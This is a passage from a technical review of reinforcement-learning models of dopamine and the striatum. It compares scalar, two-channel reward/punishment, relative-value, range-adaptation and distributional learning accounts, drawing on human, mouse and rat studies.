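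The grid contained no punishments, so the result supports treating outcomes that are better than expected differently from those that are worse, but it provides little evidence about losses. Morita and colleagues claim an advantage only for certain changing environments.

### Background dopamine and optimistic predictions

In OpAL*, background dopamine affects how the agent weighs what it has already learned. Romero Pinto and Uchida (2023), in *Tonic dopamine and biases in value learning*, argue that it also affects what the agent learns, because D1 and D2 receptors respond to different concentrations. Dopamine occupies half of the D2 receptors at 10 nanomolar (nM) but occupies half of the D1 receptors only at 1,000 nM. Normal levels are about 50 to 100 nM.

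With a standard binding curve, a 20 nM dip in dopamine frees 8.3% of D2 receptors from a baseline of 50 nM, but only 2.0% from a baseline of 100 nM. A 20 nM burst occupies another 1.8% of D1 receptors from the 50 nM baseline and 1.6% from the 100 nM baseline. Doubling background dopamine therefore greatly weakens the signal for worse-than-expected outcomes but hardly changes the signal for better-than-expected ones.

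An agent that learns more from positive errors becomes too optimistic. If its learning rate is twice as high for positive errors as for negative ones, and decay is negligible, it values a 50% chance of a reward of 1 at about 0.67.

Romero Pinto and Uchida reanalysed an experiment on mice that had learned to associate smells with a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of reward. Five mice had damage to the habenula, a region that influences dopamine neurons, and seven had sham surgery. The mice with damage licked more in anticipation of uncertain rewards, and this effect grew over several sessions, as a learned bias would. Their dopamine neurons fired faster at rest, but the average balance between responses to positive and negative errors had not changed. This suggests that background dopamine caused the bias. However, the researchers simulated dopamine levels in the striatum from firing rates rather than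 measuring them.

They also cite a brain-imaging study in which people who could produce more dopamine learned better from gains but not from losses. That fits the theory, although a correlation cannot show that dopamine caused the difference.

### Do NoGo neurons learn about the wrong action?

OpAL changes the NoGo weight of the action the agent has just taken. *Dynamics of striatal action selection and reinforcement learning* (Lindsey, Markowitz and colleagues, 2025) points out that real connections may not work this way, because dopamine changes connections onto neurons that were active. In the usual account of action selection, when an animal chooses action 1 over action 2, the active neurons are the Go neurons for action 1 and the NoGo neurons for action 2. If the result is bad, the dip in dopamine strengthens the NoGo neurons for action 2, so the animal becomes less likely to choose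 action 2, even though action 1 caused the bad result.

The dip may also correctly weaken the Go neurons for action 1, but this might only cancel the error. In simulations of a two-choice task, this circuit learned when correct choices brought rewards but failed when wrong choices brought punishments, the kind of learning that the NoGo pathway handles in most models.

Lindsey and colleagues propose that once the animal has chosen, the striatum receives a copy of the command. The copy excites both the Go and the NoGo neurons for the chosen action. If Go and NoGo stand for the activity of an action's two groups of neurons, the changes caused by a prediction error δ are

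change in Go ∝ δ × Go

change in NoGo ∝ −δ × NoGo

change in (Go − NoGo) ∝ δ × (Go + NoGo)

The choice depends on the difference between the two groups' activity, but learning depends on the sum. Suppose the chosen action has a Go activity of 0.6 and a NoGo activity of 0.4. If the copy adds 1 to each, the difference stays at 0.2, so the choice does not change, but the sum rises from 1 to 3. The chosen action therefore receives three times as much of the credit or blame as it would without the copy. With this addition, the simulated circuit learned from both rewards and punishments.

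The copy also lets the striatum learn from actions that other brain regions have chosen, which makes its learning off-policy.

Recordings from freely moving mice fit the proposal. Just before a mouse began a particular movement, the Go neurons associated with that movement were more active than usual and the associated NoGo neurons were less active. Once the movement was under way, both groups became more active. The pattern also appeared in four mice when researchers recorded both types of neuron at once. The usual account predicts instead that NoGo neurons are active when the animal is not making their associated movement. But these sessions included no explicit rewards, so the recordings show that the predicted activity exists, but not whether mice need it to learn from bad outcomes.

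## Whether people learn gains and losses separately

The Go and NoGo models divide learning by whether an outcome is better or worse than expected. Valence-partitioned reinforcement learning divides it by valence, meaning whether the outcome itself is good or bad. Kenneth Kishida's group at Wake Forest University School of Medicine tested this model on people choosing between chances to win or lose money, including three whose dopamine the group could measure directly.

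### Two errors and two values

*Sub-second fluctuations in extracellular dopamine encode reward and punishment prediction errors* (Sands, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) gives each channel its own value, prediction error, learning rate and discount factor. The updates otherwise match MaxPain's, including the worst-case backup for losses. This backup makes no difference in the paper's experiments because each trial contains only one choice. The agent adds Q+ and Q− for each option and usually chooses the option with the higher total.

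The model differs from a scalar learner when an expected outcome does not occur. Suppose a person has learned to expect a gain of 0.6 from one option and a loss of 0.6 from another.

| Event | Scalar error | Gain error (δ⁺) | Loss error (δ⁻) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The expected gain does not arrive | −0.6 | −0.6 | 0 |
| A loss of 0.6 arrives unexpectedly | −0.6 | 0 | −0.6 |
| The expected loss does not arrive | +0.6 | 0 | +0.6 |
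| A gain of 0.6 arrives unexpectedly | +0.6 | +0.6 | 0 |

A scalar learner treats a missing gain like an unexpected loss, and an avoided loss like an unexpected gain. A two-channel learner has the same total error for both events in each pair, but a different channel learns from each event.

### Dopamine recordings during brain surgery

Measuring dopamine this directly requires an electrode deep in the brain, so the group worked with patients who already needed surgery. Three people with essential tremor, a movement disorder, were having electrodes implanted to control their symptoms. On the way to the implant site, surgeons placed a thin carbon fibre in the caudate, part of the striatum, to measure dopamine ten times a second. Eight other patients contributed only their choices to the analysis.

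The patients made up to 150 choices between pairs of images and received their winnings in real money. Three images paid $1 or nothing, with a 25%, 50% or 75% chance of the dollar, and three others cost $1 or nothing with the same chances. Only gain images appeared in the first 25 trials. The next 50 trials also included pairs of loss images, and the last 75 allowed any pairing. The amounts also changed in this phase, so the image with a 75% chance of a gain became worth less on average than the one with a 25% chance.

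The researchers fitted a scalar model and a two-channel model to the choices. They then tested whether dopamine differed between the events that each model labelled as better and worse than expected. The preprint reports these results, where p is the probability of a difference at least this large if there were no real effect:

| Source of the errors | Gain trials | Loss trials |
|---|---|---|
| Scalar model | Different after 200–300 milliseconds (overall p = 0.016) | No significant difference (p = 0.72) |
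| Two-channel model | Different after 200–300 milliseconds (overall p = 0.06) | Different after 400–600 milliseconds (overall p = 0.0045) |

Sands and colleagues conclude that dopamine can signal both reward and punishment prediction errors, possibly through independent pathways. Their equations are meant to describe a punishment system that fires more when a punishment is larger than expected. Liebenow and colleagues cite animal studies in which some dopamine neurons do respond to punishment with more activity. But in the human recordings, dopamine on loss trials was lower after worse-than-expected events than after better-than-expected ones, as it would be if it signaled a scalar error. These recordings are compatible with a single dopamine signal that responds more slowly to losses than to gains.

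The scalar model's errors did not match dopamine on loss trials, even though the two models usually agree about results, because losing a dollar is worse than a loss image's average and losing nothing is better. Most of the disagreement between the models probably came from the moments when the images appeared and when the patient chose, which the analysis also included. The patient had received nothing at those moments, so the sign of the error depended on small differences between learned values.

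The tests on loss trials also treated 474 events from three patients as independent. This makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because events from the same person share a brain, electrode position and fitted settings. The researchers compared only positive with negative errors, so the results do not show whether dopamine tracks the size of a loss. They also trained a program to distinguish the two kinds of error using the dopamine signal. It succeeded on loss trials only with the two-channel labels, but the researchers had chosen its time windows from the same recordings.

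Essential tremor probably does not affect the dopamine system, so these patients are more suitable than people with Parkinson's disease. Still, the full group of eleven was 48 to 82 years old, and the recordings came from one region during surgery. Sands and colleagues say it is not yet known whether the findings extend to other regions and to healthy people. Wake Forest University School of Medicine's *Research Shows Human Behavior Guided by Fast Changes in Dopamine Levels* (2023) describes dopamine release less cautiously, as crucial for encoding both kinds of error.

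Animal research gives a reason for doubt. In *Recent advances in understanding the role of phasic dopamine activity*, Schultz (2019) accepts that unpleasant events activate some dopamine neurons, but attributes this to either the physical impact of the stimulus or its unpleasantness. To him, the neurons do not seem to signal a prediction error for punishment.

### Choices, feelings and brain scans

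In a companion study, *Valence-partitioned learning signals drive choice behavior and phenomenal subjective experience in humans*, Sands, Jiang and colleagues (2023) scanned the brains of 47 people doing the same task. They compared the models in two ways. The first, model evidence, is the probability of the observed choices under a model, averaged over all its possible parameter values. A model with unnecessary parameters scores lower because it spreads its predictions over more possibilities. The second estimates how well a model predicts choices that were not used to fit it.

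The two-channel model's log evidence was higher by 78.1 in a group of 20 people and by 78.4 in a group of 27, both very large margins. The fitted learning rate was 0.66 for losses and 0.20 for gains, although the 95% interval for the difference just included zero.

After about a third of the trials, participants rated how they felt about the result. An unexpectedly large loss affected these ratings about four times as strongly as a disappointing gain, with coefficients of −1.4 and −0.33. A scalar error does not distinguish the two. However, the researchers predicted the ratings only from the two-channel model's values and errors, so a scalar error combined with the amount won or lost might have predicted them just as well.

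In the scans, gain errors correlated with activity in the lower striatum and loss errors with activity in the upper striatum, but both also correlated with activity in the anterior insula and the anterior cingulate cortex. The researchers describe this partial overlap as consistent with earlier work by Seymour, Daw and colleagues, *Differential encoding of losses and gains in the human striatum* (2007). In that study, people saw images that predicted both a possible gain and a possible loss. Error signals for gains were relatively stronger towards the front of the striatum, and those for losses towards the back. Both studies suggest some specialisation, but a scanner measures blood flow, so neither can show which chemical carries the signals or whether each region stores its own value.

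### Why a better fit does not prove there are two channels

In the scanner study, the only rival was a scalar learner with one learning rate. The dopamine study also tested a scalar learner with different learning rates for positive and negative errors, on the eleven patients and on 42 healthy people. The table shows how much each model improved on the simplest scalar learner:

| Model | Settings per person | Gain in log evidence, patients | Gain in log evidence, healthy people |
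|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar, two learning rates | 4 | 19.4 | 101.8 |
| Two channels | 5 | 33.3 | 103.8 |
| Two channels, two learning rates each | 7 | 34.2 | 119.9 |

Among the healthy people, adding a second learning rate to the scalar model closed 98% of its gap with the two-channel model. The remaining gap of 2.0 is smaller than the variation between repeated estimates of the evidence. The patients' choices favour two channels more clearly. When both models have separate learning rates for positive and negative errors, the healthy people's choices also favour two channels more clearly, by 18.1.

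Even this lead does not establish that there are two channels. In this task, gain images never bring losses and loss images never bring gains. If all values start at zero, a gain image's Q− and a loss image's Q+ therefore stay at zero, and each image has only one value that changes. A single table could store all six of these values and use one set of learning rates and discounts for gain images and another for loss images. It would make the same choices as the two-channel model on every trial, so choice data from this task could not distinguish the two models.

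The discount factors have a similar problem. In the scanner study, the median was 0.71 for gains and 0.15 for losses. The researchers interpret this as steeper discounting of future punishments, but the model always places the outcome two steps after the choice, so each discount factor acts as a fixed weight. At the moment of choice, gains count for 0.71² = 0.50 of their value and losses for 0.15² = 0.02. To show that people discount losses more steeply, a study would need to vary the delay.

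Taken literally, these weights also mean that people hardly distinguish between loss images. Under the published equations with the median settings, someone who knows the true averages would choose a 25% chance of losing $1 over a 75% chance only about 54% of the time, but would choose the better of the two equivalent gain images about 97% of the time.

### Received and avoided pain

Pain-avoidance experiments raise a different question, because the outcomes are either bad or neutral. In *Different brain systems support learning from received and avoided pain*, Jepma, Roy and colleagues (2022) asked 83 healthy people to make 144 choices between two options, each with a changing probability of painful heat on the lower leg. Before the task, participants took a placebo, levodopa (L-DOPA) or naltrexone, which blocks receptors for the brain's own opioids.

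The researchers compared two models that each stored one value per option, the expected probability of pain. One model had a single learning rate and the other had separate rates for received and avoided pain. The model with two rates fitted better in all three groups. Its typical learning rates were:

| Group | Received pain | Avoided pain |
|---|---|---|
| Placebo (28 people) | 0.72 | 0.32 |
| Levodopa (26 people) | 0.66 | 0.66 |
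| Naltrexone (29 people) | 0.72 | 0.76 |

If a person on placebo expects a 50% chance of pain, feeling pain raises the estimate to 86% and avoiding it lowers the estimate to 34%. On levodopa, avoiding pain lowers the estimate to 17%.

Jepma and colleagues infer that people have separate systems for learning about threat and safety, which is different from having separate channels for gains and losses. Pain and its absence both belong to the loss channel, so the basic valence-partitioned model has only one learning rate for this task, like the model that fitted worse. The basic model could explain the result if avoided pain counted as a gain, but then the zero point between gains and losses would have to move with expectations.

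The levodopa result also fits a scalar account in which avoiding pain counts as a better-than-expected outcome and dopamine strengthens learning from it. The naltrexone result is harder to explain, because the researchers had expected blocking opioids to weaken learning. In the fitted model, both drugs made choices more random. Neither drug changed how often people felt pain or switched options, so the finding that learning rates changed depends on the model.

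Scans of 74 of the participants give more direct support for separate systems. Error signals for received pain appeared in deeper brain regions, while those for avoided pain appeared in the frontal and parietal cortex. But the drugs did not change either signal, so the scans do not explain how the drugs affected learning.

### When the same option brings rewards and punishments

The experiments described so far kept rewards and punishments apart. In *Competing value signals impair reward-learning via dopaminergic mechanisms and increase exploration* (2026), Lin, Lee and colleagues let the same option bring rewards in one setting and punishments in another. Their four experiments included 159 people. The team is in Taiwan and is not the group behind split Q-learning.

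In the first experiment, option A had a 69% chance of a small payment and option B had a 25% chance. In other trials, B appeared with option C, and both could bring a punishment, either a loss of money or a painful electric shock. B was the safer choice, with a 25% chance of punishment compared with 69% for C. A control pair had the same chances of reward as A and B, but its less rewarding option had a milder history of punishment.

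People chose the better option less often from A and B than from the control pair. Their experience of rewards did not similarly impair their choices about punishments. The pattern was the same in the second experiment, where B was the better reward option.

A scalar learner with one value for B cannot easily explain both results. Punishments would lower B's value, which should help performance in the first experiment, where B was the wrong choice, but hurt it in the second, where B was the right one. The researchers compared 19 models, including one with a shared value for B and one with different learning rates for positive and negative errors. The best model kept a separate value for B in each pair and a record of how often B had led to punishment. It used this record only when choosing.

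This resembles a design that learns about punishment separately and combines it with reward at the moment of choice. But a simple tendency to avoid B because of its punishments should have improved choices in the first experiment, just as the shared value should have. The winning model could fit both experiments partly because it had separate settings for each type of trial. Its separate values for B show only that people distinguish between the pairs. Each pair brought either rewards or punishments, so the pair itself could determine which value people used.

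A third experiment, with 27 people, varied the amounts at stake. The interference was strongest when people could win or lose about 25 Taiwan dollars, and was not significant at 1 dollar. In a fourth experiment, 34 men took amisulpride, which blocks D2 and D3 dopamine receptors, and 38 took a placebo. At the larger amount, the interference appeared in the placebo group but not in the amisulpride group. The drug did not noticeably change performance in the control pairs, so dopamine seems to affect how people handle the conflict. This result fits either two stores of value or one store with a dopamine-dependent rule for choosing.

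### Data that could tell the designs apart

A better test would attach a gain and a loss to the same outcome and then remove both. Suppose an option always pays $5 and costs $6, and the person sees the two amounts separately. Once the person has learned this, the option stops paying or costing anything. With the median learning rates from the scanner study, and ignoring discounting, the values would change as follows:

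| Trials after the change | Scalar value (learning rate 0.16) | Q+ (learning rate 0.20) | Q− (learning rate 0.66) | Two-channel total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.00 | 5.00 | −6.00 | −1.00 |
| 1 | −0.84 | 4.00 | −2.04 | +1.96 |
| 2 | −0.71 | 3.20 | −0.69 | +2.51 |
| 3 | −0.59 | 2.56 | −0.24 | +2.32 |

The two-channel learner forgets the loss faster than the gain, so it starts to prefer the option to a guaranteed zero just after the option has become worthless. A scalar learner never does this, because its value can only move towards zero without crossing it. Different weights on gains and losses would change its starting value, and different learning rates would change its speed, but neither would make the value cross zero. The test requires the two channels to learn at different speeds, because if both learned at the scalar learner's rate, their total would match the scalar value exactly.

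Researchers can also tell people that one kind of outcome, such as losses, no longer counts. Someone who predicts gains and losses separately could then ignore the losses immediately, while someone who predicts only the total would have to learn again. Sharp, Russek and colleagues used a related approach in *Humans perseverate on punishment avoidance goals in multigoal reinforcement learning* (2022), telling 192 people on each trial either to seek reward or to avoid punishment. Participants were less flexible about punishment than about reward. When told to seek reward, they often still avoided features that had led to punishment, even though those features were now harmless.

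People can follow both kinds of instruction, which suggests that they store more than a single total. But they could follow them by remembering what each feature leads to and working out its value when they choose, without keeping a running Q+ and Q−.

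## Whether avoiding punishment needs its own channel: the evidence from context

When someone avoids a punishment, nothing happens, so there is no reward to strengthen the action that worked. A simple learner should therefore be worse at avoiding losses than at winning gains, yet healthy people learn both about equally well.

A separate loss channel could explain this if it learned faster or had more weight. Alternatively, each option could have a single value measured from a shifted zero point, as in Boureau and Dayan's account of escape. Here the zero point would be the average outcome of the situation, so an avoided loss would count as a gain.

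### The relative-value model

Palminteri, Khamassi and colleagues (2015), in *Contextual modulation of value signals in reward and punishment learning*, turned this idea into a learning rule. Their model stores a value Q for each option and a value V for each context, which in their experiment is a pair of options that always appear together:

V(s) ← V(s) + α_V [ r_avg − V(s) ]

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r − V(s) − Q(s, a) ]

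Here r is the outcome of the chosen option and r_avg is the average outcome of both options. If people see only the outcome of the option they chose, the model uses its current Q for the other option in place of the missing outcome.

Suppose one option in a loss context loses 1 a quarter of the time and the other loses 1 three quarters of the time. They average −0.25 and −0.75, so V is −0.5. Relative to V, a loss counts as −0.5 and an avoided loss as +0.5. If V averaged only the outcomes the agent received, it would rise to −0.25 once the agent always picked the better option. That option's relative value would fall to zero, and the agent's choice would again go unreinforced. Averaging over both options prevents this by keeping V at −0.5.

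Palminteri and colleagues tested the model on 28 people in a brain scanner. Two pairs of symbols brought a gain of 50 cents or nothing, and two pairs brought a loss of 50 cents or nothing. In every pair, one symbol gave the better result 75% of the time and the other 25% of the time. For one gain pair and one loss pair, people also saw what the unchosen symbol would have brought. Each pair appeared 24 times in a session, and each of the four sessions used new symbols.

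People chose the better symbol 73% of the time in the gain pair and 74% in the loss pair. When they saw both outcomes, these rates rose to 83% and 86%. An ordinary single-value learner fitted to the same choices predicted 75% and 70% without the extra information, and 83% and 81% with it.

The ordinary learner does worse with losses because its values start at zero. In a gain pair, the better option's value rises while the value of the other option, which the learner rarely tries, stays near zero. In a loss pair, both values have to fall, and the worse option's value falls too little because the learner soon avoids it. In the fitted model, the two values ended up 25.6 cents apart for gains but only 15.9 cents apart for losses, although the true difference was 25 cents in both.

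Even this learner avoids losses most of the time, so the puzzle is milder than it first seems. A separate loss channel could also close the gap by multiplying losses by 1.6, which would make the two differences equal. The stronger evidence for a moving zero point comes from how people chose when the options were separated from their original pairs.

### Preferring an option that loses money

After the last session, people took a transfer test in which they chose between the symbols in every possible pair of the eight, without feedback. A moving zero point predicts an odd result in this test. The table counts each gain or loss as 1 for simplicity, and its last two columns show how often people picked each option across all its pairings.

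| Option | Average outcome | Context average | Relative value | Chosen, after seeing one outcome | Chosen, after seeing both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better gain option | +0.75 | +0.5 | +0.25 | 78% | 83% |
| Worse gain option | +0.25 | +0.5 | −0.25 | 51% | 40% |
| Better loss option | −0.25 | −0.5 | +0.25 | 45% | 61% |
| Worse loss option | −0.75 | −0.5 | −0.25 | 25% | 17% |

If people learned only relative values, they should prefer the better loss option to the worse gain option, even though the first can only lose money and the second can only win it.

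A model with two channels and a fixed zero point predicts the opposite. The worse gain option has a Q+ of 0.25 and a Q− of 0, while the better loss option has a Q+ of 0 and a Q− of −0.25. Different learning rates or positive weights change the size of these numbers but not their signs, so the gain option always has the higher total.

People who had seen the outcomes of both options during learning chose the losing option more often, 61% to 40%. The ordinary single-value model predicted the opposite preference, 37% to 66%. The preference did not reverse when people had seen only the outcome of their own choice.

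People chose the better gain option far more often than the better loss option, so they did not learn purely relative values either. The relative-value model can explain this because its context values had not reached the true averages by the end of learning. The true averages of the gain and loss contexts were 50 cents apart, but the fitted values were 33.6 cents apart when people saw both outcomes and 22.4 cents apart when they saw only one. The zero point had therefore moved about 67% and 45% of the way to each context's true average.

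If the zero point has moved a fraction f of the way toward the average value of each context, the better loss option is worth −0.25 + 0.5f and the worse gain option is worth 0.25 − 0.5f. The preference between them reverses when f is above 0.5, which explains why it reversed only with full feedback.

This calculation also shows that feedback on the unchosen option helps but is not essential. In *Intrinsic rewards explain context-sensitive valuation in reinforcement learning*, Molinaro and Collins (2023) reanalysed an experiment by Gold and colleagues in which 75 people, 47 of them with schizophrenia or a related disorder, saw only the outcome of their own choice. The better options gave the better result 80% or 90% of the time, so f needs to exceed only 0.4 or 0.2, respectively. When a better loss option met a worse gain option, people picked the gain option only 40% of the time.

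The wording of the feedback may have contributed. The message was "Keep your money!" after an avoided loss and "Not a winner. Try again!" after a missed gain, so the experimenters had already presented one zero outcome as a success and the other as a failure.

### Two brain regions

The scans in the 2015 study suggest that the brain may use both solutions. When people saw only their own outcome, the lower striatum responded to gains and the anterior insula, a region of the cortex, responded to losses. When they saw both outcomes, the striatum also responded to avoided losses, and the insula no longer responded differently to losses and avoided losses.

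Palminteri and colleagues conclude that the brain starts with two opposing channels and relies less on the punishment channel once it knows the context. But their evidence that the reward channel takes over is indirect. The difference between the responses to good and bad outcomes shifted in the same direction in both regions, and by amounts that did not differ significantly. A single change affecting both regions could produce the same pattern.

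### Range adaptation

Moving the zero point does not make a choice over 10 cents as easy to learn as one over €1. Bavard, Lebreton and colleagues (2018), in *Reference-point centering and range-adaptation enhance human reinforcement learning*, propose that people also rescale outcomes to fit the range in each context:

relative outcome = (outcome − worst possible) / (best possible − worst possible)

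A gain of 10 cents and a gain of €1 then both count as 1 in their own contexts, and so does avoiding a loss of either size. The loss itself counts as 0. If an agent rescaled all outcomes this way before sorting them into channels by sign, none would be negative, so its loss channel would never receive any input.

Bavard and colleagues tested 60 people with gains and losses of 10 cents and €1. In the transfer test, people chose the better 10-cent gain option 71% of the time and the worse €1 gain option 41% of the time, although the €1 option paid more than three times as much on average. They also chose the better 10-cent loss option 56% of the time, compared with 42% for the worse 10-cent gain option.

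The best model mixed relative and absolute outcomes, with a weight ω on the relative part. In the transfer test, ω averaged 0.50. It was higher in the experiment that sometimes showed the unchosen outcome, and among people who had noticed that the options came in fixed pairs. Absolute values explained choices better in the first half of a learning session, and relative values did in the second half. People therefore seem to learn the context gradually instead of adjusting to it automatically.

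People with a higher ω, who relied more on relative learning, did better at the 10-cent choices during learning but made more mistakes in the transfer test. The same trade-off appeared in a larger 2021 study by Bavard, Rustichini and Palminteri, whose data Molinaro and Collins also reanalysed. It tested 800 people with gains of 1 or 10 points. When people chose between an option worth 2.5 points on average and one worth 0.75, they picked the better one only 42% of the time, because the 2.5-point option had been the worse one in its original pair.

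Later work disputes the exact form of the rescaling. *The functional form of value normalization in human reinforcement learning* (2023) compares range adaptation with divisive normalization, which divides each reward by the value of the alternatives. Range adaptation did better, but it needed an extra curve because people valued the middle of three options closer to the worst one than the simple formula predicts. *A reinforcement learning and sequential sampling model constrained by gaze data* (2026) combines two ranges, one from the whole experiment and one from the current trial.

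### Goals or habits

Molinaro and Collins suggest that people take a weighted average of the actual reward and a feeling of success, rather than rescaling outcomes. The feeling of success is worth 1 whenever they obtain the best result available. Avoiding a loss then counts as positive because the person achieved a goal. For the gains and losses in the 2018 experiment, this model is mathematically the same as Bavard and colleagues' mixture.

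To separate the explanations, Molinaro and Collins gave 50 people two sets of three options, worth about 14, 50 and 86 points in each set. The middle option of one set often appeared with only the worst option, and the middle option of the other set often appeared with only the best. The range is the same in both sets, so range adaptation predicts no preference between the two middle options. In 76% of choices between them, people picked the one that had usually been the better choice.

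The 2015 model could also explain this result, because its context value depends on the outcomes people see. The options on display averaged 44 points across all trials in one set and 56 in the other, so an outcome of 50 would be above average in the first set and below average in the second. But Molinaro and Collins found the same preference in a control experiment where all three outcomes stayed visible, which made both averages 50.

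Habit is harder to rule out, since people had also chosen the preferred middle option much more often. Wagner, Wolf and Kiebel (2025), in *Action repetition biases choice in context-dependent decision-making*, argue that repetition is enough to explain these biases. Their model learns the absolute value of each option and adds a bias, which moves towards 1 when a person chooses that option and towards 0 when they choose another in the same context. They ran nine new tasks with 351 people and reanalysed data from another 350, including the 2018 data on gains and losses. Their model fitted better than the versions of the relative-value, range-adaptation and goal-based reward models they tested.

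A bias toward repeating past choices can even reproduce the effect of feedback in the 2015 study. Suppose an option's score is its average payoff, counting each gain or loss as 1, plus the share of trials on which the person chose it. If people choose correctly 74% of the time, the better loss option scores −0.25 + 0.74 = 0.49 and the worse gain option scores 0.25 + 0.26 = 0.51. At 85%, the scores are 0.60 and 0.40, so the preference reverses. The accuracy at which it reverses depends on how much repetition counts relative to money.

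If Wagner and colleagues are right, the transfer test does not show that an avoided loss feels like a gain. A two-channel agent with a fixed zero point could make the same choices if it also had a habit of repeating its actions.

Two other studies suggest that repetition is not the whole explanation. In *The timescale and direction of influence of a third inferior alternative*, Tohidi-Moghaddam and Tsetsos (2025) asked people to report the values of three alternatives before choosing among them. Context had already distorted the reported values.

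The other study, Bordeaux Neurocampus' *Humans and Rats* (2026), reports that both species learned about a rich pair of options and a poor pair, then preferred the better option of the poor pair to the worse option of the rich pair. In one experiment, both options gave a reward half the time. According to the study's *Supplemental Tables*, people picked the option from the rich pair 17% of the time on the first transfer trial, and rats picked it 30% of the time in their first session.

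The researchers then repeated the experiments with 144 new people. On most trials, only one option appeared, and people had to select it and saw only its outcome. Each option came up 32 times this way, and each pair appeared in only eight free choices, so a person could have selected the better option of a pair at most 40 times and the worse one at least 32 times. Yet when the two critical options were equally good, people still picked the one from the rich pair only 24% of the time. Repetition could explain this only if free choices build habits much more strongly than forced ones.

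In another version, the option from the rich pair gave a reward 62.5% of the time and the one from the poor pair 37.5%. People were indifferent between them at first, as expected if the zero point had moved 40% of the way to each context's average. This is close to the 45% in the 2015 study when people saw only their own outcome. Feedback during the transfer phase reduced some of the biases in both people and the animals tested.

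### Small losses and real harm

These experiments used money, points or food, and the human and rat study included no punishments. A loss of 50 cents may be only a small reduction in a participant's earnings. In the 2015 transfer test, the choices did not affect payment. The zero point may move much less for painful or dangerous outcomes.

The mixture that fitted the 2018 data already implies a limit. With 75% and 25% chances, the better loss option gains 0.5ω from the relative part and loses 0.5m(1 − ω) from the absolute part, where m is the stake in euros. The preference for the losing option therefore requires

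m < ω / (1 − ω)

At ω = 0.5, the model predicts a reversal only for stakes below €1, with a clear reversal at 10 cents. It predicts a tie at €1 and a preference for the gain option at higher stakes.

A more demanding test would use electric shocks and treats. A fully relative learner would prefer a 25% chance of a shock to a 25% chance of a treat if the shock had been the better option in its pair and the treat the worse option in its own. If people did not, the zero point for pain would have to be at least partly fixed. Jepma and colleagues found that received and avoided pain produce error signals in different brain regions, but their participants never had to compare pain with a reward, so the finding does not show whether the zero point is fixed.

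### Two channels with a moving zero point

A moving zero point is also compatible with separate channels. *Punishments Enhance Reward Learning by Modulating Striatal Prediction Errors* (2026) reports that punishments in the same context strengthened the brain's error signals for reward, but treats this as separate from how people combine reward and punishment within one choice. Lin and colleagues in Taiwan found that an option's history of punishment impaired learning about its rewards. Punishment affected reward learning in both studies, but two channels that share a context could influence each other in this way.

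An agent could subtract the context average from each outcome and then divide the result by sign. In the loss context, an avoided loss would send +0.5 to the gain channel and a loss would send −0.5 to the loss channel. In the gain context, a gain would send +0.5 to the gain channel and a missed gain −0.5 to the loss channel. The two critical options would then have these values:

| Option | Q+ | Q− | Total |
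|---|---|---|---|
| Better loss option | 0.375 | −0.125 | +0.25 |
| Worse gain option | 0.125 | −0.375 | −0.25 |

This agent also prefers the option that loses money, so the transfer test is evidence against a fixed zero point, not against having two channels. But moving the zero point changes what the loss channel predicts. Its Q− is three times as bad for the option that never loses money as for the one that does, so it is a poor measure of actual harm.

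## Distributional learning as a rival explanation

If some neurons respond mainly to good results and others mainly to bad ones, the brain may have separate reward and punishment channels, or all the neurons may predict the same total return, some optimistically and some pessimistically. Distributional reinforcement learning works the second way. It learns the whole spread of possible returns instead of their average, and it needs no zero point between gains and losses.

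### Many predictions of one return

A distributional agent stores many values for the same situation. Each value has its own learning rates for positive errors (α⁺) and negative errors (α⁻). In a task with a single step, the prediction error is δ = r − V, and each value changes as follows:

V ← V + α⁺δ if δ is positive

V ← V + α⁻δ if δ is negative

Suppose a gamble pays 0 or 10 with equal probability. A payment of 10 raises V by α⁺(10 − V), and a payment of 0 lowers it by α⁻V. On average, V stops moving when these changes balance:

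α⁺(10 − V) = α⁻V, which gives V = 10α⁺/(α⁺ + α⁻)

With equal learning rates, V settles around 5, the average payment. It settles around 3.33 if negative errors count double, and around 6.67 if positive errors do. The lower value does not predict a loss, since the gamble never produces one.

Together, the predictors show how the payments vary. These three rewards all average 5:

| Reward | Negative errors count double | Equal rates | Positive errors count double |
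|---|---|---|---|
| Always 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 0, 5 or 10, with chances of 25%, 50% and 25% | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| 0 or 10, with equal chances | 3.33 | 5 | 6.67 |

Someone who knows only the three predictions and that the possible payments are 0, 5 and 10 can recover the middle row. The average is 5, so payments of 0 and 10 must have the same probability, p. At the pessimistic value of 4, the upward pull is (1 − 2p) × 1 + p × 6 = 1 + 4p, and the doubled downward pull is 2 × p × 4 = 8p. They balance when p is 25%. With more possible payments, the calculation needs more predictors.

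Statisticians call these resting points expectiles. *Distributional Reinforcement Learning in the Brain* (Lowet, Zheng and colleagues, 2020) explains that a small change to the rule, moving the value by a fixed step whatever the error's size, gives quantiles instead. A predictor with equal rates then settles at the median.

Tasks with several moves are harder. Suppose a coin toss leads either to the gamble or to nothing. The overall chance of 10 is then 25%, so the predictor that doubles negative errors should settle at 1.43. But if it backs up its own value for the gamble, 3.33, it settles at 1.11, because it doubles negative errors at both steps. The usual remedy is to draw a possible return from the next state's whole set of predictors. Lowet and colleagues note in their review that this is easy with quantiles but takes a lot of computation with expectiles, and that nobody knows how the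 brain would do it. *A local temporal difference code for distributional reinforcement learning* (Tano, Dayan and Pouget, 2020) proposes a code that does not need to share information across the whole population.

In artificial agents, distributional learning has raised scores on Atari games by up to two and a half times. It probably helps because the neural network has to distinguish situations with the same average but different spreads, which improves its internal description of the game. The agents do not score better by being more careful, since according to the review they still choose the action with the highest average.

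### What each scheme can and cannot distinguish

Separate reward and punishment channels keep different information than a distribution does. The channels in the table divide outcomes by source, and the last two columns give the values of two distributional predictors.

| Option | Q+ | Q− | Net return | Negative errors count double | Positive errors count double |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: +10 or −10, with equal chances | 5 | −5 | +10 or −10 | −3.33 | 3.33 |
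| B: +5 and −5 every time | 5 | −5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C: +10 and −10 every time | 10 | −10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D: nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A scalar agent values all four options at 0. The agent with separate channels cannot distinguish A from B, although A leaves it 10 worse off half the time and B never does. The distributional agent can distinguish A from B, but not C from D. If losses no longer count, only the agent with separate channels can immediately value C at 10.

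If the reward channel instead receives only positive net outcomes and the punishment channel only negative ones, options B and C send zero to both channels, just as D does. In a one-step choice, Q+ and Q− are then averages over the parts of the distribution above and below zero. A distributional agent could calculate both, so the channels would add no information.

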